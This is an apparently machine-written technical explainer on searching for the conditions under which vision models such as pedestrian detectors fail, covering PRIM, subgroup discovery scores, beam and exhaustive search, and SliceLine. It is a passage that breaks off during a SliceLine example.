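# Patient rule induction and related searches for the conditions under which vision models fail

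## Failure regions, image descriptions and labels

A computer vision model takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the main object or the position of every pedestrian. Developers usually judge such a model by its average performance on a test set, a collection of images with known correct answers. An average can hide a condition under which the model fails much more often. Since the 1990s, researchers in data mining, the search for patterns in large tables of data, have worked on finding such conditions and stating them as short rules. One of their tools is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which shrinks a region of the data a little at a time to raise the average outcome inside it. Researchers can use the same methods to look for conditions under which a vision model often fails, provided that each image is described by numbers or categories.

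Pedestrian detection illustrates the problem. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of them at one common setting. Its miss rate was 6.4 percentage points higher when the pedestrian's left ankle was out of sight than when it was visible. That difference and the effect size in the same table imply miss rates of about 10% and 3%. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector without special training on pedestrians, missed 18.9% overall, and the same calculation gives about 40% and 7%. A typical case is a person standing behind a car with only the head and upper body in view.

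### Counting failures

A *failure region* is a set of inputs, picked out by a stated condition, on which the model errs more often than it does overall. Papers also call it a "slice", "subgroup" or "blindspot". Testers build the condition from *descriptors*, which are recorded properties of an image or of an object in it, such as brightness, distance or weather. When the descriptors are numbers, the condition is often a *box*, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each of several descriptors, such as distance between 40 and 80 metres and brightness between 0 and 0.2.

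The counts below are invented. They describe a detector that a tester has run on 1,000 pedestrians, with two descriptors of two values each.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, daylight | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Near, dark | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Far, daylight | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Far, dark | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

Take the region "far and dark". Its *support*, the number or share of all examples that fall in it, is 100 pedestrians, or 10%. Its error rate is 28 out of 100. Its *coverage*, the share of all the model's errors that fall in it, is 28 out of 60, or 47%. A simple identity connects these quantities:

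$$\text{coverage} = \text{support} \times \frac{\text{error rate in the region}}{\text{overall error rate}}$$

Here that is 0.10 × 28/6, or 0.47 again. If the tester drops the limit on distance and keeps only "dark", coverage rises to 63% and support to 30%, but the error rate falls to 12.7%. Every search of this kind involves a tradeoff between a region's error rate and its size.

The table also shows why a tester should look at combinations of conditions. The detector's excess failures all come from the hundred pedestrians who are both far away and in the dark. It does no worse than its average on near pedestrians in the dark or on far pedestrians in daylight, but darkness (12.7%) and distance (13.3%) each look like a weakness when considered separately.

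Real systems can behave in this tangled way too. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. On a test track, IIHS researchers varied both a dummy's clothing and the street lighting. With the dummy in white, a Honda CR-V on low beams did not slow without street lighting, but cut its speed by an average of 95% at 10 lux and 62% at 20 lux. With reflective strips on the dummy's limbs, the car did not slow at any light level. The cars tested were 2023 models, and the technology has since improved. *AAA*, in the AASHTO Journal, reports that vehicles tested by the American motoring association of that name avoided 60% of night-time impacts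 in 2025, compared with none in 2019. The effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Why the condition has to be stated

The region "every image the model got wrong" would score best on the measures above, with an error rate and coverage of 100%. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this region is useless because it adds nothing to the list of known failures. Nobody can identify its members in new data either without already knowing which images the model got wrong.

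A tester can check a condition such as "far and dark" on new images, a safety engineer can compare it with the conditions in which the product has to work, and a developer can collect more images that meet it.

High coverage alone can therefore mislead. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested an image classifier on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, for which the right answer was always "person". It was right on 94.4% of them. They then applied DOMINO, a method that groups images by learned numerical features. Its top group held 11,726 images and 64% of all the classifier's misses, but the automatic captions for the group included "a photo of the vocalist person", which is little help to a developer. The region "woman wearing a hat", defined by the collection's own annotations, held 2,947 images with an error rate of 69%, so it covered only about 18% of the misses. But it suggests a cause (the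 classifier often answered "artifact", probably in response to the hat) and a remedy.

### Two kinds of label

A search for failure regions needs each example's *correct answer*, to show whether the model erred, and its *descriptors*, to write a rule. People call both "labels", which causes confusion because they cost money for different reasons and a tester may have plenty of one and almost none of the other.

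For a pedestrian detector, the correct answer is a rectangle around every person in the image. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compare these rectangles with the detector's own using a common test, which divides the area two rectangles share by the total area they cover and accepts a match if the result is at least 0.5. A pedestrian whose rectangle has no match counts as a miss. The number of misses also depends on how confident the detector must be before the tester accepts a detection. The miss rate of Cascade R-CNN rose from 1.2% at the loosest confidence setting in their study to 10.8% at the strictest, and that of another detector, ALFNet, rose from 7.2% to 60.6%. The measured errors therefore depend partly on the tester's choices, and a failure region found at one setting may not be the worst one at another.

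Correct answers take a lot of work to produce because someone has to go over the whole image. Checking only the detections would never reveal a pedestrian the detector missed. Each hour of this work also turns up fewer failures as the model improves. At an error rate of 6%, the search has only sixty failures to work with after a thousand pedestrians have been checked.

Descriptors add a lot of work, since recording ten properties of each pedestrian takes ten further judgements. The tester also has to choose the properties before knowing which of them matter. Some judgements are vague, such as when dusk becomes dark, and annotators need written guidance to agree on them. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider human annotation often impractical for large collections because of the time and money it takes.

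A property of the whole image, such as brightness, is available for any new photograph, but "partly hidden pedestrian" describes a person whom somebody first has to find. False alarms are even harder to describe because they involve no pedestrian whose posture or clothing could be recorded. Both of these studies compare conditions only for missed pedestrians.

### Where descriptors come from

The easiest source of descriptors is the *settings of a simulator*. A program that draws a street scene already stores the hour, the weather and the position of every pedestrian, so each image comes with both its descriptors and the correct answers. Testers can get part of this benefit by altering real photographs. *AegisBench* (2026), a set of tests for person detectors in aerial search and rescue, includes photographs darkened to fixed levels. At the mildest level, on one collection, the detector Faster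 R-CNN still found 45% of the people, while RT-DETR found none in the same images. Since Faster R-CNN could still find people, RT-DETR's failure was not just a matter of the darkness removing them from the pixels. It is less clear how well artificial darkness represents night. Real night scenes gave a consistent result, but they showed lit city streets and differed from the darkened photographs in more than light.

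*Human annotation* is the traditional source, and a small amount can be enough to derive further descriptors. The collection that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used records 17 points on each pedestrian's body, whether each point is hidden, and the direction the person faces. They used geometry to compute new descriptors from these annotations. For example, a pedestrian has bent legs if either knee is more than 12 degrees from straight. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for pedestrians with straight legs close together than for the rest. A hidden hip, knee or ankle added 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for a hidden eye, ear or nose. The angles are computed from flat images, so they can be wrong when a limb bends towards the camera.

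With *machine annotation*, a second model describes the images. Work in this literature has usually used CLIP, an OpenAI model described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Each list acts as a direction in a shared space, and the similarity between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide. Each training step processes 32,768 image-text pairs, raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of the roughly one billion wrong pairings among them.

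After training, CLIP can label images for a task on which nobody has trained it. The tester writes one sentence for each possible value of a descriptor, such as "a photo of a person wearing a hat" and "a photo of a person without a hat". CLIP computes the similarity $s_k$ between the image and each sentence, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

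The constant $\tau$, set during training, controls how strongly the probabilities are concentrated on the closest sentence. The image receives the value with the highest probability. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. Putting the category name into "A photo of a …" instead of using the bare name raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

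CLIP did poorly, however, at counting objects, recognising traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. Someone testing a driving system would want descriptors like these. Newer models that handle both text and images can do the same job but need more computation.

Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP to label pedestrians cropped from driving images by age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. They also used the dataset's record of which pedestrians were hidden. For one detector, the worst region was "partly hidden and not blurry", with an estimated error rate of 22% against 5.7% overall. The estimate includes a correction for CLIP's mistakes, and this correction can be large enough to change which region ranks as the worst.

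The fourth source, *learned numerical features*, has no named properties. The description of an image can be the list of numbers that CLIP computes for it, or that the model under test computes before giving its answer. A program then looks for clusters of images that have similar numbers and contain many errors. This can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to put on a list of properties, but somebody has to look at the images in the cluster and work out what they have in common, if anything.

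### Use in safety work

For road vehicles, the list of relevant conditions often exists before testing starts. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which a driving system is meant to work. The usual definition, repeated in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a hierarchy of terms for describing such a domain, mainly for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. The standard does not cover basic procedures for testing each attribute. A search for failure regions can help fill that gap, because it can take its descriptors directly from the domain.

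A later document, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), covers the AI components themselves in safety-related systems for series-production road vehicles. It extends two older standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on functions that are inadequate for their task even when nothing has broken. Its chapters are about defining the input space, analysing the safety of datasets, testing AI components and using the test results in safety analysis. The document sets no pass mark because, as ISO explains in the introduction, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each manufacturer has to make its own safety argument from evidence. ISO now lists the document for revision, and in October 2026 it registered a full standard on general requirements for AI safety as part of a planned ISO 8800 series.

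In a safety argument, a failure region can become a requirement to collect more data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how the results of safety analysis lead to new requirements on data collection and test procedures. The region "far pedestrians in the dark" would be a reason to collect more such images or to restrict the system to daylight.

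A region's failure rate is a poor guide to how much harm the failures cause. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing someone in a distant crowd matters less than missing someone directly in front of the car, and that evaluation should concentrate on people close by. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed the smallest pedestrians from their data before searching, partly for this reason. They also expected size to be so closely tied to error that they would otherwise have learned little else from the search.

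## How PRIM finds a region, step by step

PRIM works on a table with one row for each image or pedestrian. The table has a column for each descriptor and one more column that holds a 1 if the model erred and a 0 if it did not. The average of that last column over any set of rows is their error rate. *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999) introduced the method for any numerical outcome and tried it on scientific and commercial databases. A "bump" is a region of descriptor values where the average outcome is high.

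### The algorithm

Friedman later described the procedure in a textbook (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, 2009). Applied to a model's errors, it works as follows.

1. Start with a box that contains every row.
2. For each numerical descriptor, mark off two thin strips, one with the lowest values in the box and one with the highest. Each strip holds the same share α of the rows now in the box, typically 5% or 10%. Remove the strip whose removal leaves the highest error rate. This is *peeling*.
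3. Repeat step 2 until the box holds only some minimum number of rows.
4. Push any side of the box outwards again, as long as this raises the error rate. This is *pasting*.
5. The result is a sequence of boxes of different sizes. Choose one with the help of cross-validation, which tests boxes on rows that played no part in finding them.
6. Delete the rows in the chosen box from the table and go back to step 1 to look for another. This is *covering*.

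All the strips in step 2 are the same size, so the best one to remove is simply the one with the lowest error rate. If the box has error rate $p_B$ and the strip has $p_b$, the rate after the peel is

$$\frac{p_B - \alpha p_b}{1-\alpha} = p_B + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(p_B - p_b)$$

At α = 5%, each peel raises the box's error rate by only one nineteenth of the difference between that rate and the strip's.

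Pasting exists because peeling does not look ahead. A brightness limit that was sensible when the box held pedestrians at every distance may be too tight once it holds only distant ones. However, Bach (2024), in *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, notes that pasting may have little effect on quality and that many implementations leave it out.

Readers have to take the boxes found by covering in order, because each box describes only the rows that earlier ones left behind. Hastie and his co-authors show this on a collection of emails, 39% of them spam. The first box had eight conditions, mostly on how often certain words and characters occur. It held 14% of the emails used for the search, and 96% of those were spam. Spam made up 30% of the remaining emails. The second box had two conditions (the word "remove" is frequent and the name "george" is rare)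 and was also 96% spam. Both boxes held up on separate test emails, where they were 100% and 93% spam, although a rule with eight conditions is hard to take in.

Repeated covering also uses up the data. If each box takes a share $\beta$ of the remaining rows, then $t$ boxes take $1-(1-\beta)^t$ of the whole table, a formula that Díaz-Pachón, Dazard and Rao (2014) give in *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components*. With $\beta$ at 5%, ten boxes take about 40% of the data, and a list that long no longer singles out a few conditions.

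### What patience means

After $L$ peels, a share $(1-\alpha)^L$ of the rows remains. The number of peels needed to shrink the box to a share β is therefore

$$L = \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

If each peel removes 5% of the remaining data, PRIM needs 59 peels to get below 5% of the original data. The usual alternative is a decision tree, such as CART (classification and regression trees), which splits the data in two, then splits each part again. A tree that halves the data each time gets below 5% in five splits.

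Small tables allow fewer peels than the formula predicts, because each peel has to remove a whole number of rows. For 128 rows and α = 10%, the formula gives about 46 peels before the data run out. Hastie and his co-authors give the actual number as 29, compared with six splits for the tree. The formula works well in their larger example, where they scattered 200 points evenly over a square and assigned the outcome 1 to points inside a rectangle covering 6% of it and 0 to the rest. At 10% a time, the formula gives 26.7 peels to shrink the box to 6% of the square, and their search isolated a box containing only 1s at the twenty-seventh peel.

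Because each step is small, a bad one does little harm. A wrong peel removes 5% of the rows, while a tree that splits on the wrong descriptor may cut the failure region in half. But Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART*, advise against making α very small, because the box then follows random variation in the data.

Patience also depends on descriptors being numerical. With a categorical descriptor, PRIM removes a whole category at a time, and one category can contain much of the data. If 70% of the images show dry weather, removing "dry" discards 70% of the data in one step. Weather, clothing and most of what a model like CLIP can label are categorical, so a search over photographs may be much less patient than α implies.

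Ott and Hapfelmeier, following Friedman and Fisher, recommend treating missing values as a separate category. This suits descriptors such as clothing colour, which an annotator cannot record for a pedestrian hidden behind a car. If the final rule includes or excludes the "missing" category, the absence of a value is related to the errors.

### A worked example

Suppose brightness and distance are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A detector misses 60% of pedestrians where brightness is below 0.3 and distance is above 0.6, and 10% everywhere else. The failure region holds 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the images, and the overall error rate is 16%.

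Assume for now that labels are unlimited, so every measured rate is exact. At the first peel, PRIM compares four strips. The darkest 5% of images have an error rate of 30%, since four in ten of them are also far away. The farthest 5% have a rate of 25%. The brightest 5% and the nearest 5% both have a rate of 10%, because neither strip overlaps the failure region. PRIM removes one of these two, which raises the error rate in the box from 16% to 16.3%.

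The search keeps trimming the bright end and the near end. As long as the box contains the whole failure region, its error rate is $0.10 + 0.06/\beta$, where β is the share of images left in the box. Lowering the upper limit on brightness to 0.3 takes about 23.5 peels, and raising the lower limit on distance to 0.6 takes about 17.9, or about 41 in total.

| Peels | Images left | Error rate in box | Coverage | Next strip, if there are 1,000 labels |
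|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16% | 100% | 50 images |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 75% | 30 |
| 20 | 36% | 27% | 60% | 18 |
| 30 | 21% | 38% | 51% | 11 |
| 41 | 12% | 59% | 45% | 6 |
| 59 | 5% | 60% | 18% | 2 |

The error rate rises slowly at first and then steeply. It levels off at 60% once both limits reach the edge of the region, and any further peeling discards failures without raising the error rate.

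With plenty of labels, a tree would also find this region, in two cuts, first at brightness 0.3 and then at distance 0.6. PRIM's smaller cuts help when the data are too noisy to show where those two cuts belong. This fits the simulations of Ott and Hapfelmeier, in which trees did best in simple settings and PRIM did best in harder ones, such as those with few observations or weak effects.

### A thousand labels and twenty irrelevant descriptors

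Now suppose the tester has 1,000 labelled images, and that the table has twenty more numerical descriptors with no connection to the errors. A strip at the first peel holds 50 images. The error rate measured in a strip of $n$ images with true rate $p$ has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

A strip on an irrelevant descriptor is a random sample of the images, so its true rate is 16%, and its observed rate has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. The two useful strips, the brightest and the nearest images, each have a true rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 4.2 points. PRIM has to detect a difference of six points, which is hardly more than the noise in one strip.

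There are also forty irrelevant strips, so at least one is likely to contain few misses by chance. An irrelevant strip contains eight misses on average and a useful one five, but the lowest count among the forty is most often three, and it is three or less 72% of the time.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of a wrong first cut if we treat the strips as independent. They nearly are, since strips on two different descriptors share only two or three images on average. An irrelevant strip has the lowest count outright in 57% of cases and ties with a useful strip for the lowest count in another 20%. If PRIM breaks ties at random, it cuts on an irrelevant descriptor 68% of the time.

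More labels make a wrong first cut much less likely. With 10,000, a strip holds 500 images, and the same calculation puts the chance below 1%. Thicker strips also help. With 1,000 labels and α = 10%, the chance falls to about 46%, but the search has only about 20 peels, instead of 41, to reach the region.

One wrong cut does little harm, since it removes only about six of the 120 images in the failure region and leaves the limits on brightness and distance unchanged. But it adds a meaningless condition to the rule, which a tester may waste time trying to explain. Among dark and distant images, the strip that PRIM cut away has the same true error rate as the rest of the box, so pasting it back raises the measured rate, and removes the condition, only by chance. A more reliable check is to drop each condition in turn and see whether the error rate on fresh images falls.

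Each correct peel makes the next one more likely to be correct. After 20 correct peels, the useful strips still have a failure rate of 10%, but the irrelevant ones are at 27%, so the gap has nearly tripled. Each strip is down to 18 images, which doubles the noise, so the gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 at the start. The early peels are therefore the most error-prone, because the box still contains more images from outside the failure region.

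### Choosing one box from the sequence

Peeling does not stop by itself at the right place. In the example, the true error rate stops rising after about 42 peels, but the measured rate keeps going up. At that point the box holds about 120 images and each strip holds six. With 22 descriptors there are 44 strips, each with a true rate of 60%, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of them contains at most one miss. Removing a strip with one miss takes the box from 72 misses in 120 images to 71 in 114, which raises the measured rate from 60% to 62.3% although the true rate is still 60%.

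Friedman and Fisher left much of the choice to the tester, who plots the error rate of each box against its support and picks a point on the resulting curve, called the *trajectory*. Sometimes the curve has an obvious bend, but Ott and Hapfelmeier found none when they searched the medical records of 768 women of Pima heritage for groups with a high rate of diabetes. Of these women, 35% had tested positive. They chose to look for the largest group with a rate of at least 80%, which gave a box of 140 women with limits on blood glucose, skin-fold thickness, insulin, body mass index and age. A tree fitted to the same data gave a group of 92 women, 87% of them positive, with limits on glucose and body mass index alone. The first group is larger, while the second has a higher rate and a shorter description, so neither is the correct answer. Both rates are probably too high because they come from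 the data used for the search.

A tester can get a better set of boxes to choose from by running the search several times, with different values of α or on random resamples of the rows. The tester can then discard any box that another beats on both error rate and support. On the diabetes data, this improved only slightly on a single run.

Testing the boxes on fresh data is a more objective way to choose one. The simplest way is to divide the labelled images into a search set and a confirmation set, peel on the first, and measure the failure rate of every box in the sequence on the second. The rate in the confirmation set should stop rising at about the point where further peeling only fits noise in the search set. The chosen box's rate still tends to be slightly too high, because the tester picked it from many, so a final estimate needs images that were not used for either the peeling or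 the choice.

When there are too few labels to set some aside, *cross-validation* uses each image for both peeling and measuring the error rate, but in different rounds. The tester divides the images into, say, five parts, peels on four of them, and measures the error rate on the fifth after each peel. The tester repeats this until each part has been held out once, averages the five error-rate curves, picks the best number of peels, and reruns the search on all the images with that many peels.

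In *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods*, Dazard, Choe and colleagues (2018) developed this in detail for medical data, where the outcome is the time until an event such as death. They were responding to the criticism that the original PRIM had no way to validate a region or measure its significance. They compared two ways of combining the held-out results: averaging the statistics from the separate parts, and pooling the held-out patients before calculating the statistics. They also repeated the procedure with new random divisions, since cross-validated estimates vary a lot in small samples. Every step that uses the outcomes has to happen inside the cross-validation. If a tester first picks the ten most promising descriptors using all the labels and only then cross-validates, the result is biased.

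In the vision example, five-part cross-validation on 1,000 labels leaves 200 images in each held-out part, and a box with 12% support contains 24 of them. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Another limitation, which more repetitions do not remove, is that the five searches may produce five different boxes, some with limits on irrelevant descriptors. Cross-validation therefore tests how long to peel but gives little evidence about whether the final box is the right one. Testing that box itself requires a confirmation set.

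### Regions that do not fit a box

The sides of a box are parallel to the axes, so each condition concerns one descriptor. This keeps the rule readable, but many plausible failures have a different shape. Suppose a detector fails when a pedestrian is too far away for the available light, with distance exceeding brightness by more than 0.5. Plotted on the two descriptors, this region is a triangle containing 12.5% of the images. The largest box that fits inside covers only half of the triangle, and any larger box includes images on which the detector does no worse than usual. Covering can add smaller boxes to fill the corners, but it then takes several rules to describe one weakness.

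When descriptors are correlated, PRIM may produce differently worded rules for the same failures from one sample to the next. For example, if a table records both scene brightness and the sun's height, the brightest 5% of images and the 5% with the highest sun are largely the same images, so chance decides which of the two limits enters the rule. According to Díaz-Pachón and colleagues, Friedman and Fisher showed that PRIM is likely to perform poorly when descriptors are highly correlated.

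One proposed fix is to rotate the axes to the *principal components* before peeling. These are new descriptors, each a weighted sum of the old ones, chosen to be uncorrelated and to capture as much of the variation as possible in the first few. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, a box on the rotated axes captures a higher peak, relative to its volume, than a box on the original ones. Their proof concerns a peak at the centre of the data, so it applies only loosely to failure regions, which tend to lie at the extremes, among the darkest or most distant images.

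Rotation would not help with the triangle either, because principal components depend only on the descriptors, not on the errors. In the example, brightness and distance are uncorrelated and equally spread out, so the method does not favor the diagonal. A tester who suspects such an interaction can add "distance minus brightness" to the table as a descriptor, and a single limit then describes the whole region. It is also unclear which rotated axes to peel. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues recommended those with the most variation. Liu, Díaz-Pachón and Rao (2026), in *PRIM-cipal components analysis*, have since proved that, for a broad family of distributions, two opposite strategies are equally good and neither is better in general. And a limit on a weighted sum of ten descriptors is hard to explain to a safety engineer, whereas boxes are used largely because they are easy to explain.

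Bach handles correlated descriptors while keeping the original axes. After finding one box, the method searches for a second description that covers nearly the same rows using different descriptors. If one description uses "dark" and the other uses "low sun", the tester knows that the two are interchangeable in the data and can collect images that separate them, such as a brightly lit street at night.

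### Two separate regions

Because PRIM chooses one peel at a time and never revises the whole sequence, it can miss the best box. This seems to make little difference on ordinary tabular data. Bach compared PRIM and other stepwise searches with a solver that looks for the best possible box, using 27 non-vision datasets. The stepwise searches found boxes of similar quality and were ten to a hundred times faster. Their boxes were sometimes better on new data, because the solver fitted the noise in the search data more closely.

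PRIM has a more serious problem when a table contains two failure regions. *PRIM analysis* (Polonik and Wang, 2010) was the first thorough study of the method's statistical properties, including how fast its boxes converge as data accumulate. It also identified shortcomings, and Díaz-Pachón and colleagues cite it for the point that PRIM can fail when there are two or more bumps and many descriptors.

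A small change to the worked example shows how this can happen. In addition to the region of dark, distant pedestrians, there is now a second failure region of the same size, with brightness above 0.7 and distance below 0.4, where glare might be the cause. Both regions have an error rate of 60%, and the overall rate is now 22%. Every side of the box now touches a failure region. The darkest and brightest strips have error rates of 30%, and the nearest and farthest have 25%, so removing any of them lowers the error rate in the box.

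If this table also had an irrelevant descriptor, its strips would have the average error rate of 22%, which would make them the best ones to remove. Removing them would not change the error pattern across brightness and distance, so PRIM would make the same choice at the next peel. It would keep trimming the irrelevant descriptor until the box reached the minimum size, and the box's error rate would still be 22%. More labels would make this outcome more certain, because the fault lies in judging each strip by its average over all the other descriptors. Covering would not help either, since it starts only after the search has found a first region.

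Splitting the table before peeling does solve the problem. If the tester searches the images with brightness below 0.5 separately, only the dark and distant region is left, and the brightest and nearest strips in that half are back to 10%. Local sparse bump hunting (Dazard and Rao, 2010) automates this idea. It uses a tree to divide the data into parts with at most one bump each, rotates the axes within each part, and then runs PRIM there. Testers of vision systems can often choose a split from experience, such as day and night images.

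PRIM can sometimes recover two separate regions. In their simulations, Ott and Hapfelmeier hid two equal boxes in tables with six descriptors, four of them irrelevant. A version of PRIM given the true size of the boxes was among the best methods at recovering them, except when they lay at the edges of the data. The trees did worse as the boxes grew, probably because no single first split separates a chessboard-like pattern, and clearly better when the boxes moved to the edges. The corner regions in the example above are therefore especially hard for PRIM. They are also realistic, since detectors tend to do poorly at the extremes of light and distance.

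## Other ways to search: scored subgroups and rule lists

PRIM follows one path from the whole table to a small box, and when the data contain two failure regions it may reach neither. *Subgroup discovery*, a data mining approach from the same decade, scores many candidate regions and reports the best ones. A candidate is a set of conditions joined by "and", such as "far and dark". A *quality function* scores each candidate, usually by combining the region's error rate with its size.

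### How size changes the ranking

A popular quality function is *weighted relative accuracy*:

$$\text{WRAcc} = \frac{n}{N}\,(p - p_0)$$

The region has $n$ of the $N$ images and an error rate of $p$, and the overall error rate is $p_0$. Multiplying the score by $N$ gives the number of errors in the region beyond those expected at the overall rate.

Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of 10,000 images. Region A contains 200 images with an error rate of 30%, and region B contains 3,000 images with an error rate of 12%. Multiplying each region's share of the images by its excess error rate gives A a score of 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 and B a score of 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006. B ranks higher because it has 60 more errors than expected, compared with 40 for A. A developer would probably learn more from A, where the classifier fails three times as often as usual.

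In the pedestrian counts at the start of the report, "far and dark" and "far" tie with a score of 0.022. "Far and dark" has 28 misses, compared with 6 expected at the average rate, and "far" has 40, compared with 18 expected. Both have 22 extra misses, although their error rates are 28% and 13%. The detector misses far pedestrians in daylight at exactly its average rate, so adding them to the region leaves the score unchanged. If it missed them slightly more often than average, the broader region would score higher.

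A tester can weaken the size term by raising size to an exponent between 0 and 1. *Robust subgroup discovery* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2021) gives this general form. With an exponent of 0.5, "far and dark" scores 0.070 and "far" scores 0.040. With an exponent of 0, only the error rate counts, and a region holding a single misclassified image would get the top score. The exponent expresses how much the tester cares about size, so the data cannot determine which one is right.

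Some errors are quantities, such as the distance between a pedestrian's true and predicted position. Boley, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery*, found that for such quantities, the usual scoring functions favour large groups with widely scattered values. In their data on simulated gold clusters, the top-scoring group for high energy contained many clusters with energies below the overall median. Their correction multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the values in the group spread out. The correction is unnecessary for yes-or-no errors, because the error rate already determines the spread.

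### Beam search and exhaustive search

The number of candidate regions grows quickly. Ten descriptors with four values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, because a region can fix each descriptor at one of its values or leave it free. Only 8,440 of these combinations have between one and three conditions. Numerical descriptors can allow far more regions. A descriptor with 1,000 distinct values allows about 500,000 intervals, and two such descriptors allow about 250 billion boxes.

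*Beam search* examines a small part of this space. It scores each condition on its own and keeps the best few, say ten. It then adds each possible further condition to those ten, keeps the best ten results, and repeats this up to a maximum number of conditions. In the example with ten descriptors, it would score about 720 regions to reach three conditions.

This can miss a failure that depends on two conditions jointly. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians whose clothing matches the background, dark on dark or light on light, and 2% of the others. If the four combinations of clothing and background are equally common, the overall miss rate is 11%. It is also 11% for dark clothing, light clothing, dark backgrounds and light backgrounds, so each scores zero. If the table has twenty other descriptors, ten conditions with small chance differences can fill the beam, and the search drops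 clothing and background before combining them. A search over all pairs would give "dark clothing and dark background" a score of 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225.

*Exhaustive search* is guaranteed to find the best region among the candidates it allows. Boley and colleagues point out that it can also show that no strong region exists, which they consider often as important as finding one. In a safety argument, a beam search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no such region exists, whereas an exhaustive search shows that no combination of the recorded conditions scores above a given level on the test images. It cannot rule out a failure that depends on something nobody recorded.

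### Skipping branches without losing the best answer

An exhaustive search does not have to score every candidate. Adding a condition to a region can only remove images from it, so a region with $E$ errors has no narrower version with more than $E$. The best conceivable narrower version keeps every error and drops every correct answer. It has $E$ images and an error rate of 100%, so its weighted relative accuracy is

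$$\frac{E}{N}\,(1 - p_0)$$

If this bound is below the best score found so far, the search can skip every narrower version of the region. Boley and colleagues describe the general method, called *branch-and-bound*.

In the pedestrian example, the search finds early on that "far" scores 0.022. "Near" has 20 misses, so no subgroup within it can score more than 0.020 × 0.94 = 0.0188. "Daylight" has 22 misses and a bound of 0.0207. Both bounds are below 0.022, so the search can skip "near with dark clothing", "daylight and rain", and every other combination that includes either condition, however many descriptors the table has. "Dark" has 38 misses and a bound of 0.0357, which is above 0.022, so the search has to continue there.

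If the tester asks for the ten best regions, the search compares each bound with the tenth-best score, so it can skip less. It can skip more if the tester accepts a region that is guaranteed to reach, say, 90% of the best possible score.

### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, adapted this approach to the errors of machine learning models. With $w$ as a weight between 0 and 1, their score is

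$$w\left(\frac{p}{p_0} - 1\right) - (1-w)\left(\frac{N}{n} - 1\right)$$

The first part of the score rises with a region's error rate, and the second lowers the score of small regions. The whole table scores zero, and SliceLine reports only regions that score higher.

The choice of weight matters more than it may seem. Since a region's coverage is its support times $p/p_0$, some algebra shows that a region with support $s$ scores above zero only if

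$$\text{coverage} > s + \frac{1-w}{w}\,(1-s)$$

Sagadeeva and Boehm describe $w = 0.5$ as balanced and use it as the default in their listing of the algorithm, but no region can qualify at that weight because its coverage would have to exceed 100%. The Python library sliceline defaults to 0.6, which requires a region to contain more than two thirds of all errors. Most of the experiments in the paper use 0.95, at which a region with 1% of the images needs an error rate 6.2 times the average. In the classifier example, only region B qualifies at 0.95, while at 0.97 both regions qualify and A ranks higher. A tester who runs the search with one weight and finds nothing should try others before concluding that the model has no weak spots.

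The search starts with single conditions and adds one condition per level. Before it counts the images in a new candidate region, it checks the candidate's *parents*, the regions formed by removing one of its conditions. If the pedestrian table also records rain, for example, the parents of "far, dark and rain" are "far and dark", "far and rain", and "dark and rain".

| Parent | Pedestrians | Missed |
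|---|---|---|
| Far and dark | 100 | 28 |
| Far and rain | 60 | 9 |
| Dark and rain | 40 | 12 |

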